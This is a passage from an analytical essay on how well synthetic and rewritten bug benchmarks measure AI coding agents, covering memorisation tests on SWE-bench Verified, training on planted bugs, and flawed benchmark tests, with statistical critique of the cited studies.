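GPT-5.1-Codex passed 76.1% of the single-line tasks but had the lowest precision, 39.7%. To test whether artificial bugs caused such gaps, the researchers ran a blinded study with judges who had more than five years of Python experience. The judges saw a shuffled set of 100 programs from the new benchmark and 100 from DebugBench, matched by subject and number of bugs. For each program, they said whether the bug had occurred naturally or a language model had injected it. They were right 55.0% of the time (95% interval 48.1% to 61.7%, p = 0.179), and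 the researchers found no evidence that experts could reliably tell the two kinds apart.

The paper doesn't report the number of judges or the study's statistical power, but the interval corresponds to 200 judgments. A study of that size would have had a 79% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 60% among the judges, but only a 26% chance of detecting one of 55%. Detecting 55% reliably would have required about 780 judgments. The result therefore rules out only large differences.

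A more basic problem with the study is that the DebugBench bugs were artificial. Tian and colleagues collected correct solutions from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, and prompted GPT-4 to insert a bug of a chosen type into each. They made tasks with several bugs by merging the single bugs by rule. They chose this method over using collections of existing bugs, such as Defects4J, because it gave them more control over the bug types and reduced the risk that models had seen the answers. Three programmers later checked 180 of the tasks and found that 93.2% resembled real debugging situations, but the programmers had no real bugs to compare them with.

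Language models had injected the bugs in all 200 programs, so a judge who could always recognize injected bugs would have answered "injected" every time. That judge would have scored exactly 50%, because the study counted that answer as wrong for DebugBench. The Precise Debugging Benchmark paper calls DebugBench a "synthetic debugging benchmark" in one place and its bugs "naturally occurring" in another. At most, the study shows that judges had trouble telling newer models' bugs from GPT-4's. A valid version could draw its natural half from wrong answers that people submitted to programming contests, like those in ConDefects.

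The same mistake affects the replication, in which the researchers ran three models on 40 single-bug DebugBench tasks to see whether the pattern held for natural bugs.

| Model | Tasks passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 90.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 79.4% |

The pass rates differ by only one or two tasks, but GPT-5.1-Codex again has much lower precision than the other two. Its tendency to change more code than necessary therefore isn't limited to one way of injecting bugs. No test has yet shown whether it does the same with mistakes that people make.

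### When resemblance is enough

If injected tasks matched real ones in every feature that affects performance, models would rank the same on both. Nobody has a complete list of those features, but researchers could test whether a given list is good enough. They would run several models on a large mixture of real and injected tasks, and use the listed features to predict which tasks each model solves. Then they would add whether each bug was real or injected as another predictor. If that hardly improved the predictions for any model, the list would include most of what matters, and a new benchmark that matched real tasks on those features would have good evidence in its favour. It would be sensible to start with the number of separate places a fix has to change and the size of the repository, two features that Al-Haque and Johnson found useful for predicting success.

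Without such a test, resemblance is useful only for screening out poor bugs before spending money on model runs. Eslamloo and Roy's comparison of six bug writers is a screen of this kind. Real bugs from the same source should go through the screen too, mixed in with the injected ones under the same conditions. If the screen rejects many of the real bugs, or if the judges can't recognise obviously fake ones, it isn't measuring realism.

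A screen can also throw away useful tasks. The invented benchmark Q ranked models perfectly although it was far too easy, and APTBench's questions about installation errors ranked models fairly well although most of them were invalid. The SWE-at-Scale results are a small test of whether more realistic-looking bugs rank models better. The engineers liked the SWE-at-Scale+ bugs best, and those bugs ranked the four models in the same order as the real issues. But the engineers also liked the original SWE-at-Scale bugs, which ordered only four of the six pairs of models correctly, the same number as SWE-smith's unpopular function edits. Three of the four models were within about five points of one another on the real issues, so these differences in ranking could be noise.

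## Rewriting real tasks without changing their behaviour

Injected bugs may always differ from real ones in some way nobody thought to measure. Another design avoids this problem by keeping a real bug, its fix and its tests, and changing only how the code looks. The same model attempts both the original and the rewritten version of each task, so differences between projects or between bugs can't explain a change in score.

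Suppose the shop's code is public, including the fix for the zero-star bug. A rewritten copy of the faulty function might look like this:

```python
def mean_score(marks, floor=3):
    """Mean of the marks, or None if there are fewer than `floor`."""
    if len(marks) < floor:
        return None
    kept = [m for m in marks if m]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept)
```

A model that has only memorised the published fix to `average_rating` may not recognise the bug here, while one that can follow the code's logic should find it as easily as in the original.

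### Three reasons for a lower score

A model may do worse on rewritten tasks because it memorised the originals. But the rewriting may also have made the tasks harder, or broken something so that even a correct fix fails the tests.

Breakage is the easiest of these to check. Before giving the rewritten code to any model, researchers can run the tests on it. Tests that passed before should still pass, and tests that failed because of the bug should still fail. Researchers can then translate the human fix into the new form, apply it, and confirm that every test passes.

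Researchers can check whether rewriting itself makes tasks harder by applying the same kind of rewrite to tasks newer than the model's training data. The model can't have memorised those fixes, so any drop in its resolve rate must have another cause. If the rate drops by 10 points on old tasks and 4 on new ones, memorisation could account for the 6-point difference. This estimate assumes that rewriting adds the same difficulty to both sets, so the new tasks should be similar to the old ones in everything but age.

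Researchers can also measure how familiar each original task is to the model. If memorisation explains the drop in scores, scores should drop most on the most familiar tasks.

Remembering a fix is different from knowing a project, though. A programmer who has used Django for years will find bugs in it faster than a newcomer. That knowledge is a real advantage for work on Django but little help with a company's private code. Rewriting a task can take away both the memory of the fix and the familiarity with the project at once.

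### Disguising SWE-bench Verified

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SchrodingerRepo, a system that disguises the issues in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers first looked for signs of memorisation by giving models parts of each issue report, a few at a time, without access to the code. Human experts judged whether a model's answers contained details it had not been given. Every model showed signs of memorisation on more than 65% of the issues, and on more than 18% it recalled part of the fix or the tests. The 65% includes cases where a model only named an affected file or function, which a model that knows Django could sometimes guess from the report.

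SchrodingerRepo has four levels of disguise:

1. Reports: a language model rewords the issue report, and another checks that no necessary information is missing (unlike rewording that imitates users' requests, which may leave information out).
2. Names: the project's own files, folders, classes and functions get new names, used consistently. `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Names from Python and outside libraries stay the same.
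3. Order: functions and classes move around within a file, as far as their dependencies allow.
4. Code: an agent rewrites the code around the bug so that it does the same thing, bug included, in a different way.

At the second level, a translator changes the names in everything the agent reads and changes them back in the agent's commands, so the repository stays unchanged. The third and fourth levels alter the code, but to save computing time they alter only the files or passages that the human fix touched.

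The researchers ran the test suites on the reordered and rewritten code, and kept a version only if the working features still worked and the bug remained. An engineer reviewed the reworded reports. For the new names, the researchers relied on limits built into the translator, which changes only names and reverses only substitutions it made earlier in that run. Reviewers also inspected 100 random samples from each level. The new names were therefore checked less directly than the other code changes, although they turned out to matter most. Passing every human fix through the translator and back, then running the tests, would be a stronger check.

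All the models ran in mini-swe-agent, a simple agent, with a limit of 250 steps per issue. The results for disguised issues are averages over three disguises.

| Model | Original | Reports | Names | Order | Code | All four | Average steps, original and all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% | 20 and 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% | 11 and 20 |
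| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% | 46 and 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | | | | | 42.3% | 51 and 92 |

With all four levels applied, resolve rates dropped by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini had the largest drop, but it attempted only the 300 issues with the strongest signs of memorisation, so its result isn't comparable with the others. New names alone account for all of DeepSeek's drop and most of GPT-5.1's.

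The models also took more steps on the disguised code. For the two models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 82% to 84% of the extra steps were spent navigating the project, searching, reading and running small experiments, rather than editing or testing. Agents spend many steps this way on any issue, so the figure would be more informative alongside the share in ordinary runs. On one Django issue, the agent took 37 steps with the original code and 217 with the disguised code, and submitted the same fix both times. In the original, it searched for a familiar method name in a familiar folder and found the faulty file immediately.

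Searches may have taken longer because models had memorised where things are, or because the new names were less informative. "Ledger" is an odd name for a database query, and a newcomer who had never seen Django would probably find the disguised version harder too. The disguise also affected answers to 144 questions about three other projects, which involved no bug fixing. GPT-5.4-mini's average score fell from 70.4 to 65.7. DeepSeek's score barely changed, but it took 43% more steps.

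### A control with 19 solved tasks

To test whether the disguise makes tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied all four levels of the disguise to 110 issues newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. They conclude that the disguise removes familiar cues without making the tasks intrinsically harder.

Nineteen solved tasks are too few to establish that. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini's resolve rate fell by 24% of its original value. The same proportional loss here would be only four or five tasks, or about 4 points. If, for example, the model had failed five of the 19 tasks after they were disguised but solved five others, the 95% interval for the change would extend about 5.6 points either side of zero. The control makes another 11-point drop unlikely, but the disguise could still lower the resolve rate by the same proportion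 on new tasks as on old ones.

The effort figures are more informative, because every run contributes to them. The disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's steps by 8% on the new issues and by 76% on SWE-bench Verified. Within the new issues, the increase was larger in well-known, long-established projects. Both results suggest that familiarity matters, though they don't show whether the model knew the project or remembered the fix. The new issues were also much harder for the model before the disguise, so the two sets differ in more than age.

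A better control would use new issues from the same projects. Models would know the projects but could not have seen the fixes. If rewriting the tasks lowered scores on new Django issues as much as on old ones, memorised fixes would not explain the drop.

### Rewritten Java bugs

Several studies have applied the same design to repairing single functions. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) used nine transformations to rewrite functions from Defects4J, the collection of old Java bugs. Three replaced names with synonyms or similar alternatives, and the others made small changes such as turning one kind of loop into another. Each model saw a failing test and made ten attempts at the original function and ten at the rewritten one. An attempt succeeded if at least one suggested repair passed all the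 tests.

| Model | Bugs included | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% |

The table includes only bugs that a model repaired at least once in their original form. This selection would produce a drop in the success rate even if rewriting had no effect. Suppose a model has a 6.1% chance of repairing any bug, however the code is written. In ten attempts at each original, it would repair about 47% of the bugs at least once, with an average success rate of 13.1% on those bugs. In ten new attempts at each of those same bugs, its average success rate would be 6.1%. These rates almost exactly match StarCoder2's results. The selection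 effect is much smaller for models that repair most of their bugs repeatedly, and it is too small to explain all of Llama's drop. A second set of attempts at the originals would show the size of the effect for each model.

As a control, De Koning and colleagues used GitBug-Java, a collection of bugs from January to October 2023. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o did slightly better on the rewritten versions, while GPT-4o-mini dropped by 8.7 points, which was not statistically significant. These results cover only 37, 17 and 15 bugs. The researchers report that the models' training data ended in October or November 2023, so the models may have seen these bugs in training, even though the bugs were recent.

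They also tested directly for a link with familiarity. For the four open models, they measured how probable each model found the original file, on the assumption that a model finds text it has seen before more predictable. In the more familiar half of the bugs, the drop tended to be larger the more familiar the file was. The paper's abstract calls the relationship strong, but the rank correlations were only 0.17 to 0.40, and the highest, StarCoder2's, was not statistically significant. For three of the four models, the drop also grew again among the least familiar bugs, which memorisation can't explain. (Predictable code isn't always memorised, either. It may just be repetitive.)

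Renaming alone barely reduced performance, except for Gemma. For Claude and GPT-4o, lower performance was most clearly linked to turning an `else if` into a nested `if`. In SchrodingerRepo, by contrast, renaming caused most of the drop. One likely reason is that De Koning and colleagues gave each model the faulty function, so the models didn't need names to navigate a project.

A drop can also come from the tools around a model. In *DynaFix*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compare two repair systems that use GPT-4o. Their own system, also called DynaFix, shows the model the values of variables while the program runs. The earlier system, ReinFix, looks up similar past fixes. The comparison covers 467 pairs, with the rewritten bugs taken from Defects4J-Trans, a set of transformed Defects4J bugs made by other researchers.

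| System | Originals repaired | Rewritten bugs repaired | Repaired in both forms | Only the original | Only the rewritten bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaFix | 180 | 156 | 113 | 67 | 43 |
| ReinFix | 237 | 135 | 108 | 129 | 27 |

The paper emphasises the share of original repairs each system kept, which was 63% for DynaFix and 46% for ReinFix. That measure exaggerates the loss because it leaves out bugs that a system repaired only in their rewritten form (the last column). Repair is partly random, and DynaFix repaired 43 such bugs. Its total number of repairs fell by 13%, and ReinFix's fell by 43%.

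Much of ReinFix's loss may have come from its search for similar fixes, which found a close match for 78 bugs before rewriting and 30 after. If so, the model's memory of Defects4J would explain only part of the loss, and the original score would have overstated how well the system works on projects with no similar fixes to look up.

### Drops without a published fix to remember

Rewriting can also lower scores on injected bugs, which have no published fix. In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) planted simple faults in 1,307 Python and Java programs and asked ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to name the faulty line. When a model found the fault, they rewrote the program and asked that model again. In 78% of cases, across 750,013 tasks in all, the models missed a fault they had previously found.

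Some of these rewrites were meant to mislead. They gave variables names that obscured their purpose, replaced comments with false ones, or inserted dead code, which never runs. Average accuracy was 29.0% with misleading names, 25.6% with misleading comments and 20.4% with dead code. A person might also reasonably trust a false comment, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model can't reason about code.

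This study has the same selection problem as the Java study, because the researchers retested only correct answers. Many models had found fewer than a third of the faults at first, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky.

Selection may also explain why shuffling the functions in Java programs, which adds nothing misleading, reduced accuracy by 83%. Of the faults that models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% in the last. Shuffling would therefore tend to move those faults further down, where models do worse. In SchrodingerRepo, where agents could search the files, reordering lowered scores by at most 3.4 points.

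In *HEJ-Robust*, Rabbi and Yang (2026) made 1,450 variants of short Java functions containing manually injected bugs. They tested five small models trained specifically for repair, from the PLBART and CodeT5 families, which date from 2021. Renaming one local variable cut the share of bugs repaired within ten attempts by 50.5% to 57.3%. The best model's share fell from 24.8% to 12.3%. This was the only transformation that caused drops of more than 50%, although the abstract says several did. Renaming a parameter in the same way changed scores by less than 6% in either direction, and the paper gives no firm explanation for the difference. These results are weak evidence about current models, but they show that one kind of rewrite can have far more effect than another that looks equally harmless.

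### Rewrites that change the program

Rewriting tools preserve behaviour less reliably than their descriptions suggest. In *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025) applied 39 published transformations from four earlier projects to C and C++ functions. They checked up to 20 results from each by hand and found that 23 of the 39 had changed what the code did.

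One transformation moved a loop counter's declaration inside the loop, although a second loop later in the function needed it. Another tool renamed variables without allowing for functions that contained assembly code. Many of the tools were written for other data or for whole files, so they may have worked better in their original setting. A single wrong result was enough to fail a transformation, so the 23 failures don't mean that 59% of rewritten programs were wrong. A faulty transformation could also pass, since one that breaks 10% of programs has a 12% chance of producing 20 correct results in a row.

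Running the tests catches many such errors, but only in behaviour the tests cover. Even Rabbi and Yang's printed example of one transformation is questionable, because it wraps a line in a block that ignores any error, so the program now continues after a failure that used to stop it.

A rewrite can also be correct but look unlike anything a programmer would write. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Neural Program Repair with Natural Robustness Testing*, Le-Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) interviewed four senior developers and concluded that a rewrite should not make the code less readable or break the conventions of the surrounding code. Ten other developers then judged about 1,100 rewrites of Defects4J bugs by these standards and found 58.8% natural and 19.3% unnatural. Rewrites that restructured whole statements did worst, with 62.4% judged unnatural.

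Some drops in score may be due to strange code, since only 52.4% of the rewrites that changed a repair system's result were natural. Natural rewrites still changed the results for 8.8% to 29.4% of bugs, depending on the system, and some of those changes were improvements. De Koning and colleagues later chose their transformations from those that developers had rated highly, so the smaller drops they found are harder to attribute to strange code.

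### Which score predicts later work

A drop after rewriting may show that the original score overstated what a model can do with unfamiliar code, but it doesn't show which score better predicts performance on unseen tasks. In SchrodingerRepo, GPT-5.4-mini led GPT-5.1 by 2.2 points on the original issues and trailed it by 0.6 on the disguised ones. Both gaps are small, and the study doesn't show which order holds on unseen tasks.

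Rewriting tasks can lower a score without making it more accurate. GPT-5.4-mini resolved 46.8% of the original issues, 35.6% of the disguised ones and 17.3% of the new ones. The disguised score is closer than the original to the score on new issues, but reducing the original score by a quarter would bring it about as close.

In a direct test, researchers would run many models on both the original and rewritten versions of the benchmark. Once enough issues newer than all of the models had appeared, they would run the same models on those issues, in the same agent. They would then compare how well the original and rewritten scores had predicted the models' ranking and resolve rates on the new issues. They should also check whether using both scores improves the forecast, since each may contain information that the other lacks.

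The number of models needed depends on how similar the two scores are. Suppose the original scores correlate at 0.8 with later results, the rewritten scores correlate at 0.9 with those results, and the two scores correlate at 0.9 with each other. A study would then need about 35 models for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the first two correlations, by a standard approximation for correlations that share a variable. The new issues should come from both famous and little-known projects, because the original scores might better predict work on Django while the rewritten scores better predict work on private code.

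The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who also tested DynaFix and ReinFix on real bugs newer than the models' training data. ReinFix had repaired more of the original Defects4J bugs, and DynaFix more of the rewritten ones. On the newer bugs, DynaFix repaired 26 of 44 and ReinFix 21 with GPT-4, and DynaFix repaired 18 of 29 and ReinFix 15 with GPT-4 Turbo. The ranking on the newer bugs therefore matched the ranking on the rewritten bugs rather than the originals. But neither lead is statistically significant, and with only two systems to rank, chance alone would give the right order half the time.

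## Training on synthetic bugs and testing on real ones

In a training experiment, researchers train a model on planted bugs, then test it on real ones. If its score on real bugs rises, something it learned from the planted bugs carried over. A correlation between finished models' scores on planted and real bugs can't show this, because newer models tend to be better at everything.

The experiment doesn't show that planted bugs make a good benchmark, though. A task can be useful for training models but too easy to distinguish strong models from weak ones.

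### Detectors that worked only on planted bugs

Before language models could repair whole projects, researchers trained smaller neural networks to spot simple mistakes, such as using the wrong variable. They had few real bugs to train on, so they planted bugs in correct programs, and they typically tested the detectors on more programs altered the same way. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) notes that such detectors could exceed 90% accuracy on these tests, yet have a precision (the share of warnings that point to a bug) below 10% on real repositories.

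Part of that gap is arithmetic. If a share b of functions are buggy, and the detector flags a share t of the buggy ones and a share f of the clean ones, its precision is

bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

A detector that correctly classifies 90% of buggy functions and 90% of clean ones has a precision of 90% on a test set that is half buggy. The real test set for wrong variables in He et al. has 336 buggy functions and 61,539 clean ones. The same detector would flag 302 of the buggy functions and 6,154 of the clean ones, so its precision would fall to 4.7% even if these bugs were no harder to detect. With one bug for every 2,000 clean functions, a ratio He et al. cite from earlier work, precision would be below 0.5%.

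He and colleagues separated the effect of bugs being rare from the difference between planted and real bugs by changing a synthetic test set in two steps. First they replaced the planted bugs with real ones, keeping the set half buggy. Precision fell by 7%, and recall, the share of bugs caught, fell by 56%. Then they added a large amount of clean code, and precision dropped to 3%. The rarity of bugs therefore explains most of the lost precision but not the lost recall, because adding clean code doesn't change the share of bugs caught.

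How rare bugs are doesn't matter for a repair benchmark, since every task contains one. The lost recall is more worrying because it came from changing the kind of bug.

The researchers call the whole problem distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model learns from and the data it is used on. They address it by training in two phases, first on about 147,000 planted bugs and as many clean functions, then on 626 real bugs and 118,888 clean functions. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for wrong-variable bugs.

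| Training | Bugs caught, out of 336 | Warnings | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs, half the functions buggy | 119 | about 3,470 | 3.4% |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 | none |
| Planted and real bugs mixed together | 81 | about 1,430 | 5.7% |
| Planted bugs, then rare planted bugs | 21 | 59 | 35.6% |
| Planted bugs, then rare real bugs | 46 | 71 | 64.8% |

The last two rows differ only in whether the bugs in the second phase were real. Using real bugs roughly doubled the number of bugs caught and nearly doubled the precision, but a detector trained on real bugs alone flagged nothing. For a second kind of mistake, wrong operators, training on real bugs alone did work, and starting with planted bugs raised recall from 25.9% to 44.0%. Training on planted bugs therefore helped detectors find real ones, even though scores on planted bugs were a poor predictor of performance on real ones.

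Scores on real bugs predict performance better than scores on synthetic ones. He et al. ran their detector on 1,118 other repositories and checked 100 of its warnings about variables. Fifty pointed to bugs and ten to other faults, such as unused variables. That total of 60% is close to the detector's 65% precision on the real-bug test set. Of 100 warnings about operators, 80 concerned code quality and only six pointed to bugs, so a detector's success with operators depends on whether its users want code-quality warnings.

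### What coding agents learn from practice

Researchers usually train a coding agent by having a strong model, the teacher, attempt the tasks. They keep the runs that pass the tests and train a weaker model, the student, to reproduce them.

*SWE-Synth* (Pham, Phan and colleagues, 2025) created bugs by deleting functions and classes and having a language model rewrite them. Eleven people with Python experience, asked to tell these bugs from real ones, were right 55% of the time. A model trained on the synthetic bugs resolved 15.3% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite, compared with 13% for one trained on SWE-Gym, a collection of real issues. All the models received logs of failing tests instead of issue reports, so these scores aren't comparable with ordinary SWE-bench Lite scores.

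The synthetic collection had 9,459 bugs and the real one 2,438. The difference in score is also only seven issues out of 300, which would be significant under McNemar's test only if the two students disagreed on fewer than 13 issues. When Pham and colleagues trained on 1,000 successful runs from each collection, the scores were 11.7% for synthetic and 11.3% for real. The model had already scored 11.0% before training, so these similar scores aren't good evidence that the two collections are equally useful. Training made more difference on BugsInPy, a set of real Python bugs, where the score rose from 11.7% to 17.7% with synthetic bugs and to 19.6% with real ones.

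Training had larger effects in the SWE-smith experiments. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,016 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's successful runs raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from about 7% to 40.2%. Yang and colleagues also compared kinds of bug by training a smaller model on 507 successful runs for each kind.

| Bugs in the training tasks | Median lines changed | Resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified |
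|---|---|---|
| Human changes, undone by a model | 14 | 9.2% |
| Functions rewritten by a model | 24 | 8.8% |
| Rule-based changes | 5 | 8.6% |
| Functions a model edited to add a bug | 3 | 5.7% |

Each figure has a margin of error of 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the first three are too close to rank. Bugs made by rule-based changes were about as useful for training as bugs made by undoing human changes, even though rule-based changes have the least realistic origin.

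Harder training tasks didn't produce better students either. Yang and colleagues trained students on tasks rated 2, 4, 6 and 8 for difficulty, and the students resolved 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2% of the issues, respectively. In SWE-Synth, rewriting whole classes produced harder bugs than rewriting functions, but the student trained on the class bugs resolved 9.7% of issues, compared with 12.0% for the student trained on the function bugs.

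One explanation is that student models mostly learn how to work as an agent: how to search a project, reproduce a fault, edit a file and stop. Yang and colleagues trained students on bugs from the same pool but varied how the task description presented them. A student trained with written reports later tried to reproduce the bug in 379 of 500 SWE-bench runs, while a student given failing tests instead tried in 127.

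The choice of teacher, the model whose runs a student model is trained on, can matter far more than the choice of bugs. Sonwane and colleagues, who developed BugPilot, trained students on runs from three different teachers, using similar bug collections. The student trained on Claude Sonnet 4's runs resolved 49.9% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 31.4% for GPT-5's student and 21.6% for GPT-4o's, although GPT-5 had solved more of the training tasks than Claude. The researchers think Claude was the better teacher because it wrote more explanation between its actions.

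Some of what students learn is about the code itself. Yang and colleagues made rule-based bugs in an old version of SymPy, a mathematics library, and gave their 32-billion-parameter model 700 more runs on these bugs alone. It then resolved 42.4% of later, real SymPy issues, up from 33.3%, but there were only 22 of these issues, so the gain amounts to two more resolved.

### Bugs made by accident

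In BugPilot, bugs arise when an agent tries to add a feature and accidentally breaks existing tests. Sonwane and colleagues compared these bugs with ones that the same kind of agent planted on purpose, with SWE-smith's bugs, and with bugs from R2E-Gym, which were made by undoing human changes. All the solve rates below are for the same agent.

| Source of bugs | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
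|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (real issues) | 66.9% | 65.7% | 29.3% |
| R2E-Gym (human changes undone) | 63.5% | 68.7% | 32.8% |
| SWE-smith | 65.9% | 77.5% | 29.4% |
| Planted on purpose by an agent | 54.6% | 67.8% | 13.4% |
| Accidental | 41.4% | 53.4% | 18.5% |

Accidental bugs were the hardest for the two stronger models. GPT-5 led Claude by 12 points on these bugs but trailed it by one point on real issues, so accidental bugs were no better than SWE-smith's bugs at reproducing the close result on real issues. The newer models in *SWE-at-Scale* also scored lower on such bugs than on real issues, though that comparison probably rests on few tasks.

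Accidental bugs may be difficult for reasons other than realism. The change that introduces one touches 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for SWE-bench Verified, and is about 11 times as long. Roughly half of its lines are documentation. It is also debatable whether some of these changes are bugs. In one published example, the agent improved the colour contrast in Pygments, a library that highlights code. A test then failed with a message containing congratulations and a request to update the stored contrast values. A model might have to undo the improvement to pass the test.

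For the training comparison, Sonwane and colleagues started with a student model already trained on 5,621 runs on R2E-Gym and SWE-smith bugs. They then trained it on about 1,200 more runs from a single source and averaged its scores over three test runs on SWE-bench Verified.

| Source of the added runs | 32-billion-parameter student | 14-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 41.1% |
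| Planted on purpose by an agent | 49.9% | |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% | |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7% | |
| Accidental | 51.9% | 40.4% |

The researchers conclude that accidental bugs are more efficient training data, which may be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The lead over SWE-smith is 1.4 points, or seven issues, and could easily be chance. Across three runs, the same student solved roughly a quarter of the issues in some runs but not in others. That variation alone gives the difference between two three-run averages a standard error of about 1.1 points. The smaller student also got slightly worse.

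### Larger collections and self-made bugs

*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares synthetic and real training data on a larger scale than earlier work, using the same teacher model and training method for three datasets. A student model that started at 22.0% on SWE-bench Verified reached 54.8% with SWE-Gym's real issues, 54.6% with SWE-smith's synthetic bugs, and 64.0% with the researchers' own collection of real changes.

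They conclude that real data is "inherently more effective", but the first two results are tied. Their own collection draws on 5,200 repositories, compared with 11 for SWE-Gym and 128 for SWE-smith, and Yang and colleagues had found that adding repositories improves a student model even when the number of runs stays the same. The tie suggests that each real task may be more useful for training, since SWE-smith has about 20 times as many tasks as SWE-Gym. To test that, the researchers would have to compare real and synthetic data with the same number of tasks and repositories.

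In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one model alternate between planting bugs and repairing them, and rewarded it for repairs that passed the tests. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The model saw no written issue reports during this training, only tests that specified the correct behaviour, yet its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Because the study used no teacher, these gains can't be explained by a teacher's habits.

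When the same starting model was trained by reinforcement learning on human-written issues in the same software environments, it did worse throughout. Part of the gain may come from better use of the agent's tools, but the comparison model had the same chance to learn that. This comparison is the best evidence that skill at repairing planted bugs carries over to real issues.

The kind of bug made some difference to how much the model learned. When Wei and colleagues simply asked the model for bugs, it tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and learned least from them. Removing large pieces of code worked better, and combining removals with reversals of earlier code changes worked best.

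More synthetic practice doesn't always help. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), which generates new tasks from a model's earlier attempts, raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.6, 5.8 and 7.8 points after one, two and three rounds. Two other methods in the same comparison, SPIRAL and Absolute-Zero, peaked at gains of 1.8 and 2.4 points in the second round and then declined. A third, R-Zero, ended 0.8 points below its starting score.

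Gains can also be limited to some kinds of task. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a student model on a teacher model's runs on more than 6,500 SWE-smith tasks. The student's score rose from 27.7% to 30.8% on SWE-bench Pro but fell from 11.0% to 9.8% on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks. That drop is within the variation between runs, so the training probably made little difference there.

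### Do the two scores rise together?

Developers who use a synthetic score to guide training need to know whether performance on real tasks rises with it. The direct test is to save copies of a model during training and run each one on both real issues and planted bugs it wasn't trained on. Non-exhaustive searches of preprints found no study that does this over a whole training run. The charts in the main text of Wei and colleagues' paper track only scores on real tasks. *Libra* (2026) reports real-task scores at three stages of synthetic training, but it trains a catalogue that helps a model find code, not the model itself.

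Liang and colleagues come closest, in a small preliminary experiment. They chose five planted bugs that their student model had failed to repair in any of four attempts, and trained it briefly on a teacher model's repairs. The student then repaired three of the five in some attempts, and the number of real issues it resolved rose from 195 to 204 out of 722. However, a model may repair a bug on a later attempt without having learned anything, and the gain on real issues would be statistically significant only if the student's results before and after training differed on no more than 21 issues.

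The Django study by Shibaev and colleagues compares a model before and after training on SWE-smith. After training, the model scored higher on the real tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The share of deleted methods it could rewrite, the study's synthetic measure, also rose when the model ran in an agent but barely changed when it ran without one.

BugPilot shows that a model can outscore another on synthetic bugs and still resolve fewer real issues. Sonwane and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train their 32-billion-parameter student for 25 steps on accidental bugs. By the last step it repaired more than half of them, while Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 41.4%. On SWE-bench Verified, the student resolved 52.4% of issues and Claude resolved 66.9%. The comparison on accidental bugs favours the student, which had probably practised on many of them more than once. But a developer who tests on the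 bugs used for training would see this kind of score and rank the student above a model that resolves 14.5 percentage points more of the real issues.

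## How well the real-world benchmarks stand for real work

Most of the studies so far treat the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified as the outcome a synthetic benchmark should predict. SWE-bench Verified takes its issues from real projects, but its makers chose which issues to include, what to tell the model and what counts as success. If those choices make it a poor guide to software work, a synthetic benchmark could predict its results perfectly and be an equally poor guide.

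### Tests that reject correct fixes

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench issues and keeping 500 that seemed sound. In February 2026 it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 issues that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each issue, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

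They judged 82 of the 138 issues (59.4%) to be seriously flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one issue was a request to make a diagram-drawing tool show Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a working solution that uses another name fails at once. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that weren't part of the issue. One change to SymPy had fixed three separate problems, but the task describes only the third, and models that fixed it often failed the tests for the other two. The other flawed issues, 5.1% of the 138, had assorted faults.

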